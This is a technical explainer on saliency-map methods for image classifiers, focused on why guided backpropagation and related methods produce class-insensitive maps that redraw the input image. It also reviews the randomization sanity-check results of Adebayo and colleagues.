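The gradient beat guided backpropagation every time, by between 2 and 14 points. With CNN-S, guided backpropagation was only 3 points better than always choosing the centre, but with ResNet-50 it came close to the gradient. Rebuffi and colleagues reported the best result from any layer, not necessarily the pixels. Guided backpropagation's good score with ResNet-50 might therefore come from a late layer, where the map has passed through few altered ReLUs, but their table doesn't identify the layer.

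On COCO, whose photographs are more crowded, Zhang and colleagues found smaller differences. On the difficult photographs, the gradient scored 30.1% and guided backpropagation 28.4% with CNN-S, 30.7% and 30.8% with VGG-16, and 36.3% and 27.9% with GoogLeNet. Choosing the centre of the photograph scored 19.4%.

The gradient appears to be somewhat sensitive to class, more than Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures suggested but much less than one might infer from Nie and colleagues' distances. It still missed the object in about a third or more of the difficult VOC cases.

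Smilkov and colleagues compared methods on photographs with two recognizable objects, such as a cat and a dog. They rescaled the two classes' maps to the same range and subtracted one from the other, so that pixels favouring either class would stand out. Guided backpropagation seemed by eye to separate the objects worst, and SmoothGrad best. They left the reason open.

Gu and Tresp retrained a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012. For each photograph with several labels, they made a guided backpropagation map for every class present, then compared which pixels were zero in each pair of maps. The agreement was close to 100%, so the method marked almost the same pixels whichever class they chose.

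The values at those pixels did differ, with the average of one map up to 80% lower than that of the other. A viewer would not notice this because programs rescale each map for display. Gu and Tresp took the difference as a sign that guided maps do contain information about the class. A difference in averages is weak evidence for that, since one map may be a scaled-down copy of the other, like the maps (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the small network. The maps can separate two objects only if the relative values within each map also differ.

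Gu, Yang and Tresp used photographs of zebras and elephants to test layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of a class score back to the pixels. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, with both animals visible in each. They attributed this to the masks and switches, because the same units receive a share whichever class is chosen, and argued that this also explains the behaviour of the gradient and guided backpropagation. The argument is weaker for the gradient, because pixels can rank very differently in two maps even if the same ones are non-zero, especially when positive and negative signals cancel.

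### Making the maps more specific

Several remedies subtract what the classes have in common. Zhang and colleagues created a "not elephant" score by reversing the sign of every weight in the "elephant" score. They made a guided map for each score, scaled both maps to the same total and subtracted one from the other. On the difficult VOC photographs, this raised guided backpropagation's score with GoogLeNet from 49.4% to 67.7%, above the gradient's 61.4%.

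Subtracting the map for the reversed score doesn't work with the gradient. Reversing a score only flips the sign of its gradient, so the absolute values are identical and the subtraction leaves a blank map. The guided rule discards negative signals, so when the score is reversed, its signal passes through a different set of units and produces a different map. Guided maps therefore contain usable information about the class, but extracting it requires comparing two maps.

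Gu and Tresp divided each colour channel of the guided maps for two real classes by its total, then subtracted one map from the other. They used the result to explain attacks that make a network misclassify an image. When an attack made the network label a photograph of a vulture as a "kite" (the bird), the highlighted area in their map moved from the head to the wings, while ordinary guided maps kept showing all the prominent details. They also altered the pixels that each method ranked highest in the attacked photographs, and using their maps restored more of the network's accuracy than using the others.

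Gu, Yang and Tresp's contrastive version of LRP likewise marked only the zebras for "zebra". To measure the benefit, they replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's brightest pixel and recorded how far the correct class's score fell, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. With VGG-16, the average fall was 0.37 for LRP and 0.38 or 0.39 for the two contrastive versions, compared with 0.08 for a random patch. Guided backpropagation produced the largest fall, 0.45, and the gradient produced a fall of 0.38. Guided backpropagation can evidently locate a spot that affects the network's output even though its maps barely change with the class. ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, and a spot on that object will affect many class scores at once.

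Rebuffi and colleagues proposed changing the network instead, by taking one small training step that makes the chosen class more likely before making the map. For nearly every method, this weakened the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes, but it requires one more forward and backward pass. The resulting map describes the adjusted network, which differs slightly from the one that classified the photograph.

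Guided Grad-CAM gets its class sensitivity from Grad-CAM's coarse map, which is good at finding the right object. In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM alone located the object in 74.0% of the difficult VOC cases with VGG-16 and 82.3% with ResNet-50.

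## Why does guided backpropagation redraw the image?

Guided backpropagation maps hardly change when a different class score is used, yet they resemble the photograph closely enough to look like good explanations. Nie and colleagues traced both properties to one cause. They proved that in an untrained network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image, regardless of the class chosen.

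### A layer of random filters

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Suppose it has $N$ filters $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and the image contains the patches $y_1, y_2, \dots$, all written as lists of numbers. The score of the chosen class is

$$S = \sum_j \sum_i v_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the score. Every filter entry and every output weight comes independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

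On the backward pass, the signal arriving at each ReLU is $v_{ij}$. The guided rule passes it on if it is positive and the unit is active, and the convolutional layer then multiplies it by the filter. Patch $j$ therefore receives

$$G_j = \sum_i \max(0, v_{ij})\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\;w_i$$

The finished map puts each $G_j$ back in its patch's position and adds the values where patches overlap.

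This is a sum of random filters, so one might expect noise. The photograph affects the sum only through the condition in brackets, which limits the sum to the filters that the patch activates.

### Why the active filters add up to the patch

A patch of two pixels, $y = (3, 4)$, can be drawn as an arrow, and so can a filter. The filter is active if it points within 90 degrees of the patch. With Gaussian weights, every filter direction is equally likely, so each active filter on one side of the patch has an equally probable mirror image on the other. For example, the mirror image of the filter (2, 1) is (0.4, 2.2), and the two add up to (2.4, 3.2), which is 0.8 times the patch. Over many filters, the sideways parts cancel and the parts along the patch accumulate.

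How much accumulates follows from a short integral. The part of a filter that points along the patch is a single Gaussian number $t$, which counts only if it is positive. Its mean is

$$\int_0^\infty t\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}\,dt = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

and so the mean of a filter, counted as zero when it is inactive, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\,w\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

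Here $\lVert y\rVert$ is the patch's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The positive part of an output weight also has a mean of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Output weights are independent of the filters, so each filter's average contribution is the product of the two means, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$.

With $\sigma = 1$ and $y = (3, 4)$, $y$ has length 5 and the mean contribution is 0.159 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.095, 0.127). A single filter's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each entry, much larger than the mean. Averaging 10,000 filters reduces the standard deviation to about 0.005, so the patch's pattern is clear.

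The true gradient keeps the signs of the output weights, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the mean contribution is (0, 0) for every patch. The average of 10,000 filters contains only random variation, about 0.007 in each entry. A program that rescales the map for display amplifies this variation into full-strength noise.

Each class has its own output weights, but the positive parts of these weights have the same mean, so the guided map shows the same picture whichever class is chosen. The gradient map changes to an unrelated pattern of noise when the class changes. This explains why the gradient maps of two classes differed greatly even in an untrained VGG-16.

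### Which random weights will do?

The mirror-image argument works for any isotropic distribution of weights, meaning one in which all directions are equally probable, and not just for a Gaussian. The table compares three ways of sampling a two-pixel filter, again for the patch (3, 4).

| How the filter's weights vary | Mean filter, counted when active | Angle from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | (0.239, 0.319) | 0° |
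| Ring: length 1, any direction | (0.191, 0.255) | 0° |
| Uniform: each entry between −1 and 1 | (0.125, 0.203) | about 5° |

Uniform entries fill a square, which extends further towards its corners than towards its sides, so mirror images are no longer equally probable and the mean no longer points exactly in the direction of the patch. The error is small even here, and it shrinks further for patches with many pixels, unless a few of them dominate, because a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian whatever the distribution of the terms.

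The result also covers some other backward rules, including RectGrad, which passes a signal only if the signal times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proposed RectGrad and proved that guided backpropagation is the special case with a threshold of zero. Raising the threshold removes more filters, but a filter and its mirror image have the same activation on the patch (10 for both in the example), so the rule is no more likely to keep one than the other. The remaining filters therefore still point along the patch on average.

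### Faint patches come back as strong as bright ones

The formula for the mean contribution divides each patch by its own length. A patch of (0.3, 0.4) therefore produces the same mean contribution, (0.095, 0.127), as a patch of (3, 4), although it is ten times fainter. This preserves the pattern within each patch but removes the differences in strength between patches.

If a row of four pixels has the values 8, 6, 0.3 and 0.4, and each filter covers two neighbouring pixels, the three patches have lengths of 10, 6.0 and 0.5. Dividing each patch by its length and adding up the overlaps gives a map of 0.80, 1.60, 0.65 and 0.80. The first and last pixels have the same value in the map, although the first was 20 times as bright in the image.

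In general, the map multiplies each pixel by the sum of $1/\lVert y_j\rVert$ over the patches that contain it. Nie and colleagues conclude that the map is approximately the image by assuming that all patches have the same length and by ignoring the image's borders, where fewer patches overlap. Real photographs don't satisfy the first assumption. More accurately, the map shows the image with the strength of each neighbourhood evened out. The image is still easy to recognize because an edge within a patch keeps its shape, but a faint texture can look as important as a strong outline.

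Without bias terms, no method can recover the lost strength from the masks alone, because they record only whether each weighted sum $w_i \cdot y_j$ is positive, and multiplying a patch by ten changes none of those signs. The same limit appears in *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016), which studies how to reconstruct a signal from the signs of weighted sums. All positive multiples of a signal give identical measurements, so at most its direction can be recovered.

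Nie and colleagues had to repair an error in the proof. They thank Leon Sixt, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, for pointing it out, but they do not describe it. The mirror-image argument gives an independent reason to trust the direction of the average.

### Why small patches matter

A filter with two entries has only one sideways direction in which to add noise, but a filter with 27 entries (3 by 3 pixels in three colours) has 26, so it takes more filters for the noise in all of them to average out. Nie and colleagues estimate that the required number of filters grows in proportion to the number of pixel values in a patch. For 27 values, on the order of 1000 filters should be enough to keep the error in the average filter below 0.1.

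A fully connected layer takes the whole photograph as a single patch of 150,528 values, so by the same rule it would need more than 5000 times as many units. Guided backpropagation should therefore redraw an image through a convolutional layer of ordinary size, but not through a fully connected one.

Nie and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters, each 7 pixels square and moving two pixels at a time. As the theory predicts, the guided map showed a recognizable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet maps showed noise. When a fully connected layer of 4096 units replaced the convolutional layer, all three maps showed noise.

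They then varied the sizes of both networks. Even with 70,000 units, the fully connected network's picture did not match the one from 64 convolutional filters, although its smaller input image (64 by 64 pixels) should have made the task easier.

Comparing the number of filters with the number of units understates the size of the convolutional network, because each filter has a separate unit at every position. Its 64 filters amount to more than 700,000 units. But each pixel lies in only about 12 of the overlapping patches, so roughly 800 units contribute to its value in the map, compared with 70,000 in the fully connected network. The experiment therefore still supports the idea that small patches make recovery easier.

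### How max-pooling rescues DeconvNet

DeconvNet ignores whether a unit was active, so the condition in brackets drops out of the formula for $G_j$. The sum then includes filters pointing in every direction, their mean is zero, and the map does not depend on the photograph.

Max-pooling makes the photograph reappear because the pooling switches send each signal to the unit with the largest value in its window. That unit is inactive only if every unit in the window is inactive. Each random unit has an even chance of being active, so if the four units in a 2 by 2 window were independent, all of them would be inactive in one window out of 16. In the great majority of windows, then, the signal goes to an active unit, as the guided rule would require.

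When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the cat appeared in the DeconvNet map too. The guided and gradient maps did not change noticeably. This fits Springenberg and colleagues' earlier observation that DeconvNet produced sharp pictures only with switches.

DeconvNet doesn't match guided backpropagation exactly. A window often contains several active units, but pooling selects only the largest, so DeconvNet loses some of the filters that the guided rule keeps. Nie and colleagues suggest that such mismatches cause the odd texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps. Adding filters makes the guided map's average more accurate, but wouldn't remove these patterns.

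### Deeper random networks

In a deeper network, the signals that reach the first layer's ReLUs have passed through many other layers. Nie and colleagues argue that these signals still behave like independent Gaussian numbers with a mean of zero. If so, the calculation for one layer applies unchanged.

They derive this by treating a unit's activity as independent of any one of its incoming weights, because a unit with very many inputs hardly depends on a single one. Each dependence is indeed weak, but the result for the first layer comes from adding up such weak dependences over many filters, so it is doubtful that one can neglect them in the layers above.

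Including it would probably help the image recovery. The same averaging that makes active filters point along a patch would also tend to make the signals entering a layer larger at strongly active units. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each signal equalled the unit's activation. With $\sigma = 1$, the mean contribution of a filter would then be $y/2$, which is (1.5, 2) for the patch (3, 4) and (0.15, 0.2) for the patch (0.3, 0.4), so the patches would keep their relative strengths. A deep network might therefore restore some of the brightness that a single layer loses.

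The experiments agree with the conclusion, even if one doubts this step. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient gave noise. The results in ResNet-50 were similar, except for extra grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspect that these textures come from the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, but they leave the question open.

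### What training changes

Trained filters don't point in all directions. Many in the first layer respond to edges, which affects what the map shows. Suppose a layer has only the filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On the flat patch (5, 5), both give 0, so neither unit is active and the map stays blank there. On the patch (5, 1), the first filter gives 4 and the second gives −4, so only the first unit is active and the map receives a positive multiple of (1, −1). There the map shows a bright pixel next to a dark one, which is the edge in the patch without its overall brightness.

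Nie and colleagues call the patches that activate no filter "dead zones". Later layers remove more of the image in a similar way, because patches without the patterns these layers detect have no active path to the class score. Guided backpropagation therefore produces a partial copy of the photograph, with edges emphasized and much of the background missing.

For comparison, they applied a very simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel the one to its left. Its output looked much like the guided backpropagation maps at first glance, but it marked every horizontal change in brightness, while guided backpropagation left out some of the background. The trained weights do affect the map, then, even though it resembles the output of an edge detector.

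Nie and colleagues explain why the choice of class has so little effect on a guided backpropagation map by looking at the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, which has 4096 units. They picked two of these units at random and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were nearly the same. They concluded that a guided map made from any unit in this layer would show nearly the same picture. The map for a class score combines these 4096 pictures in proportions that depend on the class, but the pictures are so similar that changing the proportions makes little difference.

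The histograms only weakly support that conclusion. Weights of 1, −1, 2 and −2 have the same histogram as weights of −1, 1, −2 and 2, but units with these weights respond to opposite patterns. Similar histograms lead to similar maps only if the positive signals average out over many inputs, as they do in the random network. This would need to be tested in a trained network.

### Mixing trained and random layers

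Nie and colleagues ran such a test by combining trained and random layers in one VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected ones. In some versions they loaded the trained weights up to a given layer and left all later layers random. In others they loaded the trained weights for every layer but one.

| Random layers | Guided map |
|---|---|
| All 16 | Fine detail of the whole photograph |
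| All after the 1st | Most patches still present |
| All after the 11th | Almost the same as with full training |
| Only the 1st | Blurry |
| Only the 5th | Clean, with much of the background |
| Only the 11th | Clean, without the background |

Loading more trained convolutional layers removed more of the photograph from the map, until about the 11th layer. After that, the map looked almost the same whether the remaining five layers were trained or random. Those five include all the fully connected layers, which the network needs to tell a cat from a dog. Because the map barely changes when their weights are random, it can't explain how the network chose between the two.

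Random weights in the first layer damaged the picture most. This is expected, since the map is a sum of first-layer filters, and the other layers only determine which filters contribute and how strongly. A viewer can therefore learn something about the early convolutional weights from the guided map, but very little about the class decision. The evidence is visual and comes from a few photographs, but it agrees with the other tests of class sensitivity.

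Nie and colleagues go further and write that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are "doing nothing but (partial) image recovery". This follows from the theorem for random networks, but for trained networks it depends on the experiments. The word "partial" is important because learned weights determine which parts of the image disappear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of explanation methods, lists guided backpropagation's insensitivity to a model's weights as an empirical finding, not a theorem.

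The theory can also be read more favourably. If only active units pass a signal, the map shows the part of the image that the network's units detected and passed on, which seems a fair description of what the early layers respond to. It is harder to call this the information that the network uses, because a VGG-16 with random weights passes on the whole photograph even though its output is unrelated to what the photograph shows.

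### A different failure in related methods

Other modified backpropagation methods also produce maps that hardly depend on the class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains why. Its main theorem concerns the $z^+$ rule, which excitation backprop and deep Taylor decomposition use. This rule divides a unit's signal among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, they receive 75%, 25% and 0% of its signal.

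The backward pass through a layer then amounts to multiplying the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices makes different starting signals more and more alike. For example, suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Layers passed | Signal started from "cat" | Signal started from "dog" |
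|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 5 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 10 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.599, 0.401) |

Each layer mixes the two entries and nothing can cancel, so the difference between the classes halves with each layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an infinite product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then affect only the map's overall scale, which programs remove when they display the map.

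Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. They replaced the signal at the last layer with random numbers, sent several such signals backward, and computed the cosine similarity between them at each layer, which is 1 when two signals point in the same direction. On 200 ImageNet photographs, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified methods they tested. Even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the median similarity for the $z^+$ rule was within a millionth of 1.

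DeepLIFT was the only modified method that did not converge. It explains the difference between a photograph's score and the score of a reference image, such as a blank one, and it lets positive and negative signals influence each other as they move backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues altered DeepLIFT to keep these signals separate, it converged like the others. This is good evidence that the other methods lose class information because their positive and negative signals don't interact.

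Gu, Yang and Tresp attributed the similar LRP maps of zebras and elephants to ReLU masks and pooling switches. The true gradient goes through the same masks and switches, yet Sixt and colleagues note that it doesn't converge, which counts against this explanation.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass, for the gradient and for a family of LRP rules that includes $z^+$, as a collection of weighted paths from the output to the pixels. Comparing these collections distinguished a trained network from a randomized one even where the finished maps looked alike. For these rules, the backward pass contains some information about the network's weights that is lost when all the paths ending at a pixel are added into one number.

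The theorem about non-negative matrices does not cover guided backpropagation. Its backward pass uses the layers' ordinary weights, many of which are negative. The pass also sets negative signals to zero between layers, so it isn't a matrix product. Sixt and colleagues say that the extra ReLU "results in a different failure" and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. In both failures, the rules discard negative values, which would otherwise let signals cancel.

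Guided backpropagation nevertheless converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in the measurements. In convolutional layers, this measure compares two signals separately at each position in the image, regardless of their strength there. Two signals could score 1 everywhere even if one were stronger on the cat and the other on the dog. A high score is therefore compatible with the small differences in relative brightness that Zhang and colleagues used when they subtracted one guided map from another.

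## What happens to the maps when weights or labels are randomized?

Nie and colleagues replaced some of a network's layers with random ones to check a theory about two methods. In the same year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed such comparisons as a general test for any saliency method. In their view, researchers had often chosen methods for their visual appeal, but a good-looking map might have little to do with the network.

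### The reasoning behind the tests

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers destroys that knowledge. If a method still produces the same map afterwards, the map doesn't depend on what the network learned and so can't explain it.

A linear model's input gradient equals its weights, so randomizing the weights changes the gradient. For example, the score $3x_1 - 2x_2$ has gradient (3, −2), and if the weights are replaced with 0.4 and 1.1, the gradient becomes (0.4, 1.1). In a deep network, and with a modified backward pass, only an experiment can show whether the map changes.

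Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The weight randomization test compares a method's maps of the same image before and after randomizing some or all of the network's weights. The label randomization test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from a network of the same design trained on shuffled labels. In their example, if a map stays the same after training on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it gives no information about how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

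Every method ignores some changes to the model or the data, and whether this matters depends on the task. Someone looking for a fault in a network's weights can't use a method that ignores the weights. We might still learn something about a network's design from a map that depends only on that design. The two randomization tests can rule out a method for a task, but, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

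### Randomizing a network from the top down

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a deep convolutional network with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9% on ImageNet. They first randomized the layer that produces the class scores and made new maps. They then repeated this in 17 steps, each time also randomizing the next block of layers down, until they reached the input. After the first step, the network could still detect fur and eyes but connected them to classes at random, and by the last step it had lost everything it had learned.

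They also randomized one layer at a time and left all the others trained, to find out which layers each method depends on.

The smaller networks used for comparison were trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One design had two convolutional layers and classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The other had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7%. The random weights came from a Gaussian distribution with its extreme values cut off, and weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

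### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, then compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of the measures were rank correlations, one using signed values and the other absolute values. These two correlations can differ greatly, as the corgi and spider example showed.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures one small window at a time, here 5 by 5 pixels. For windows $a$ and $b$ in the same position, it is

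$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average value, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows.

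The last measure is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). "Gradient" here means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the gradient of a class score. HOG divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records how much the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The correlation is high if both maps have edges running the same way in the same places.

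To find a baseline score for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a clearly positive score indicates more than chance agreement with noise. But because noise has no smooth areas, this comparison doesn't show what two unrelated smooth maps would score.

### Which maps changed

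The gradient map was sensitive to the weights. On Inception v3, its signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Grad-CAM maps changed too, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that both methods passed the test.

The paper reported that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network, however many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected this in a note published with their code. Randomizing the higher layers does not change the guided backpropagation maps, but they become distorted once the lower layers are random. Even so, the map from a completely random network looks much like the photograph. The correction fits the experiments with a partly trained VGG-16, where a random first layer blurred the guided map.

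The result for Guided Grad-CAM is harder to accept, because the Grad-CAM map did change, so its product with the guided map should have changed too. In NIPS's *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a page of conference reviews, an anonymous reviewer points out that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the draft looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel. They were bright even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. The reviewer also asked whether guided backpropagation had been implemented correctly. The later note doesn't give the cause of the error it corrects.

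Adebayo and colleagues also trained another network, Inception v4, to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones. They then made guided backpropagation maps of one X-ray with the trained network and with a completely random one, and the two maps were "virtually indistinguishable". A doctor shown the second map could not tell that it came from a network that had learned nothing about bones. However, this is a single X-ray, and the paper presents it alongside the claim of no change that later needed correcting, so it is safer to conclude that the maps are broadly similar than that they match exactly.

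### Methods that multiply by the image

Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients, in the version tested, multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a blank one. In both kinds of map, a bird was still visible after many blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed fairly high, while the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero.

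A strip of eight pixels from an image of a digit shows how this can happen. The first four are black background, with a value of 0, and the last four are part of a white stroke, with a value of 1.

| | Background | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, trained weights | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.5, −0.9 |
| Gradient × input, random weights | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, −0.8, −0.3, 0.4 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is only 0.03 when signs are kept, but 0.86 for absolute values. The background pixels are zero, so multiplying the gradient by the input blanks out the background whatever the gradient is, and both maps show the stroke. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, which gave two similar-looking pictures.

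Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, saw the same thing in VGG-19, where gradient × input showed a bird whichever layer they randomized. To fix this, they made a map for every class and kept a pixel only if its score for the chosen class was the most extreme. In a random network, each of the 1000 classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so this rule removes nearly every pixel and leaves the map almost blank. The method passes the test partly for this reason, so other evidence is needed to show that the pixels it keeps in a trained network are the right ones.

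Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure. On SSIM, Grad-CAM scored about as high as guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, although Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing. Its score may be high because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often zero over large areas, and SSIM equals 1 wherever both maps have the same constant value.

### Training on shuffled labels

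For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled "7". A network can fit such labels only by memorizing each picture's label. The researchers trained each network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled training labels correctly, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps of the same test digits from a network trained on random labels and one trained on the true labels. With random labels, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The integrated gradients and gradient × input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still easy to see.

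Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly. But for an image of a 0, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive values over most of the digit, so someone who saw only that map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

The paper nevertheless says that the failing methods are independent of both the weights and the labels. That seems too strong for labels, since a map that changes visibly does depend on them to some extent. The experiment shows that a viewer might not notice anything wrong. The evidence also comes only from small greyscale pictures, many of them bright shapes on a black background, where a map has few places to mark other than the object. A NIPS reviewer raised the further concern that the features useful for memorizing a picture may be the same ones that help to classify it.

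In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a milder and more realistic form of label randomization by training a network to distinguish birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped. For the mislabelled pictures, they compared this network's maps with those from a network trained with the correct labels. SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including the gradient. The two networks had probably learned much the same things, since the one trained with flipped labels still classified about 92% of the validation pictures correctly. The similarity is therefore unsurprising, but it means that these methods are little help in finding mislabelled pictures.

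### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector uses no network or training data, so it would fail both randomization tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for three photographs and found a striking resemblance. Guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge detector most and were also the least sensitive to randomization. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias, because edges often coincide with parts of the object that seem relevant, so a viewer can read an explanation into them.

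"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a network with one convolutional layer to explain why saliency maps show edges. The network applies a single 3 by 3 filter across a greyscale image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The derivative of this total with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active units. In a uniform region, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the derivatives differ.

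The same thing happens in one dimension. Take a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and let the flat parts continue beyond both ends. Each unit subtracts the pixel on its right from the pixel on its left, so the network's output is

$$l(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{i-1} - x_{i+1})$$

Adebayo and colleagues count a unit with an input of zero as active. Let $a_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Pixel $j$ enters unit $j+1$ with a weight of 1 and unit $j-1$ with a weight of −1, so the derivative with respect to that pixel is $a_{j+1} - a_{j-1}$.

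| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input to the unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The map is zero except at the step. This doesn't depend on how one treats a ReLU input of exactly zero, because adding 0.5 inside each ReLU makes the units on the flat parts clearly active and gives the same derivatives.

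This is the true gradient, computed without changing the backpropagation rules, and it correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. Edges in a map are therefore not enough reason to reject the method that produced it. One of the reviewers similarly argued that a one-layer convolutional network combines edge detection and pooling, so a map of edges may be the right explanation for it.

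In this example, the true gradient can rank the pixels the same way even after the weights change. If each unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_{i-1} - x_{i+1})$ instead, the derivatives are 1, 1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 1, 1. The numbers differ, but the pixels keep the same ranking, so the signed rank correlation is 1. Other weights do change the ranking. For example, reversing the original filter makes every unit active and the derivative zero everywhere.

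This network also doesn't show why guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient in the tests. Its output is a plain sum, so the signal arriving at every ReLU is 1. The guided rule therefore has no negative signals to discard, and the two methods give the same map.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) supports judging a map by tests rather than by its appearance. The paper describes a method that searches for pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output, and the method's maps can resemble those of an edge detector. When the researchers randomized all the network's weights and repeated the search on 100 ImageNet photographs, the correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.28. The selected regions hardly overlapped, with an average intersection over union of 0.04.

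### Repeating the weight test

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the top-down test with VGG-16 and a wider range of methods. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several forms of LRP were insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, both on visual inspection and on quantitative measures. The 2018 paper had not tested DeconvNet, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits that paper with the DeconvNet result.

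They also used networks trained on entirely different data to make maps of Fashion-MNIST pictures, and compared these with maps from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives averages over 190 pictures.

| Other network trained on | Gradient, SSIM | Gradient, rank correlation | Guided backpropagation, SSIM | Guided backpropagation, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
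| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

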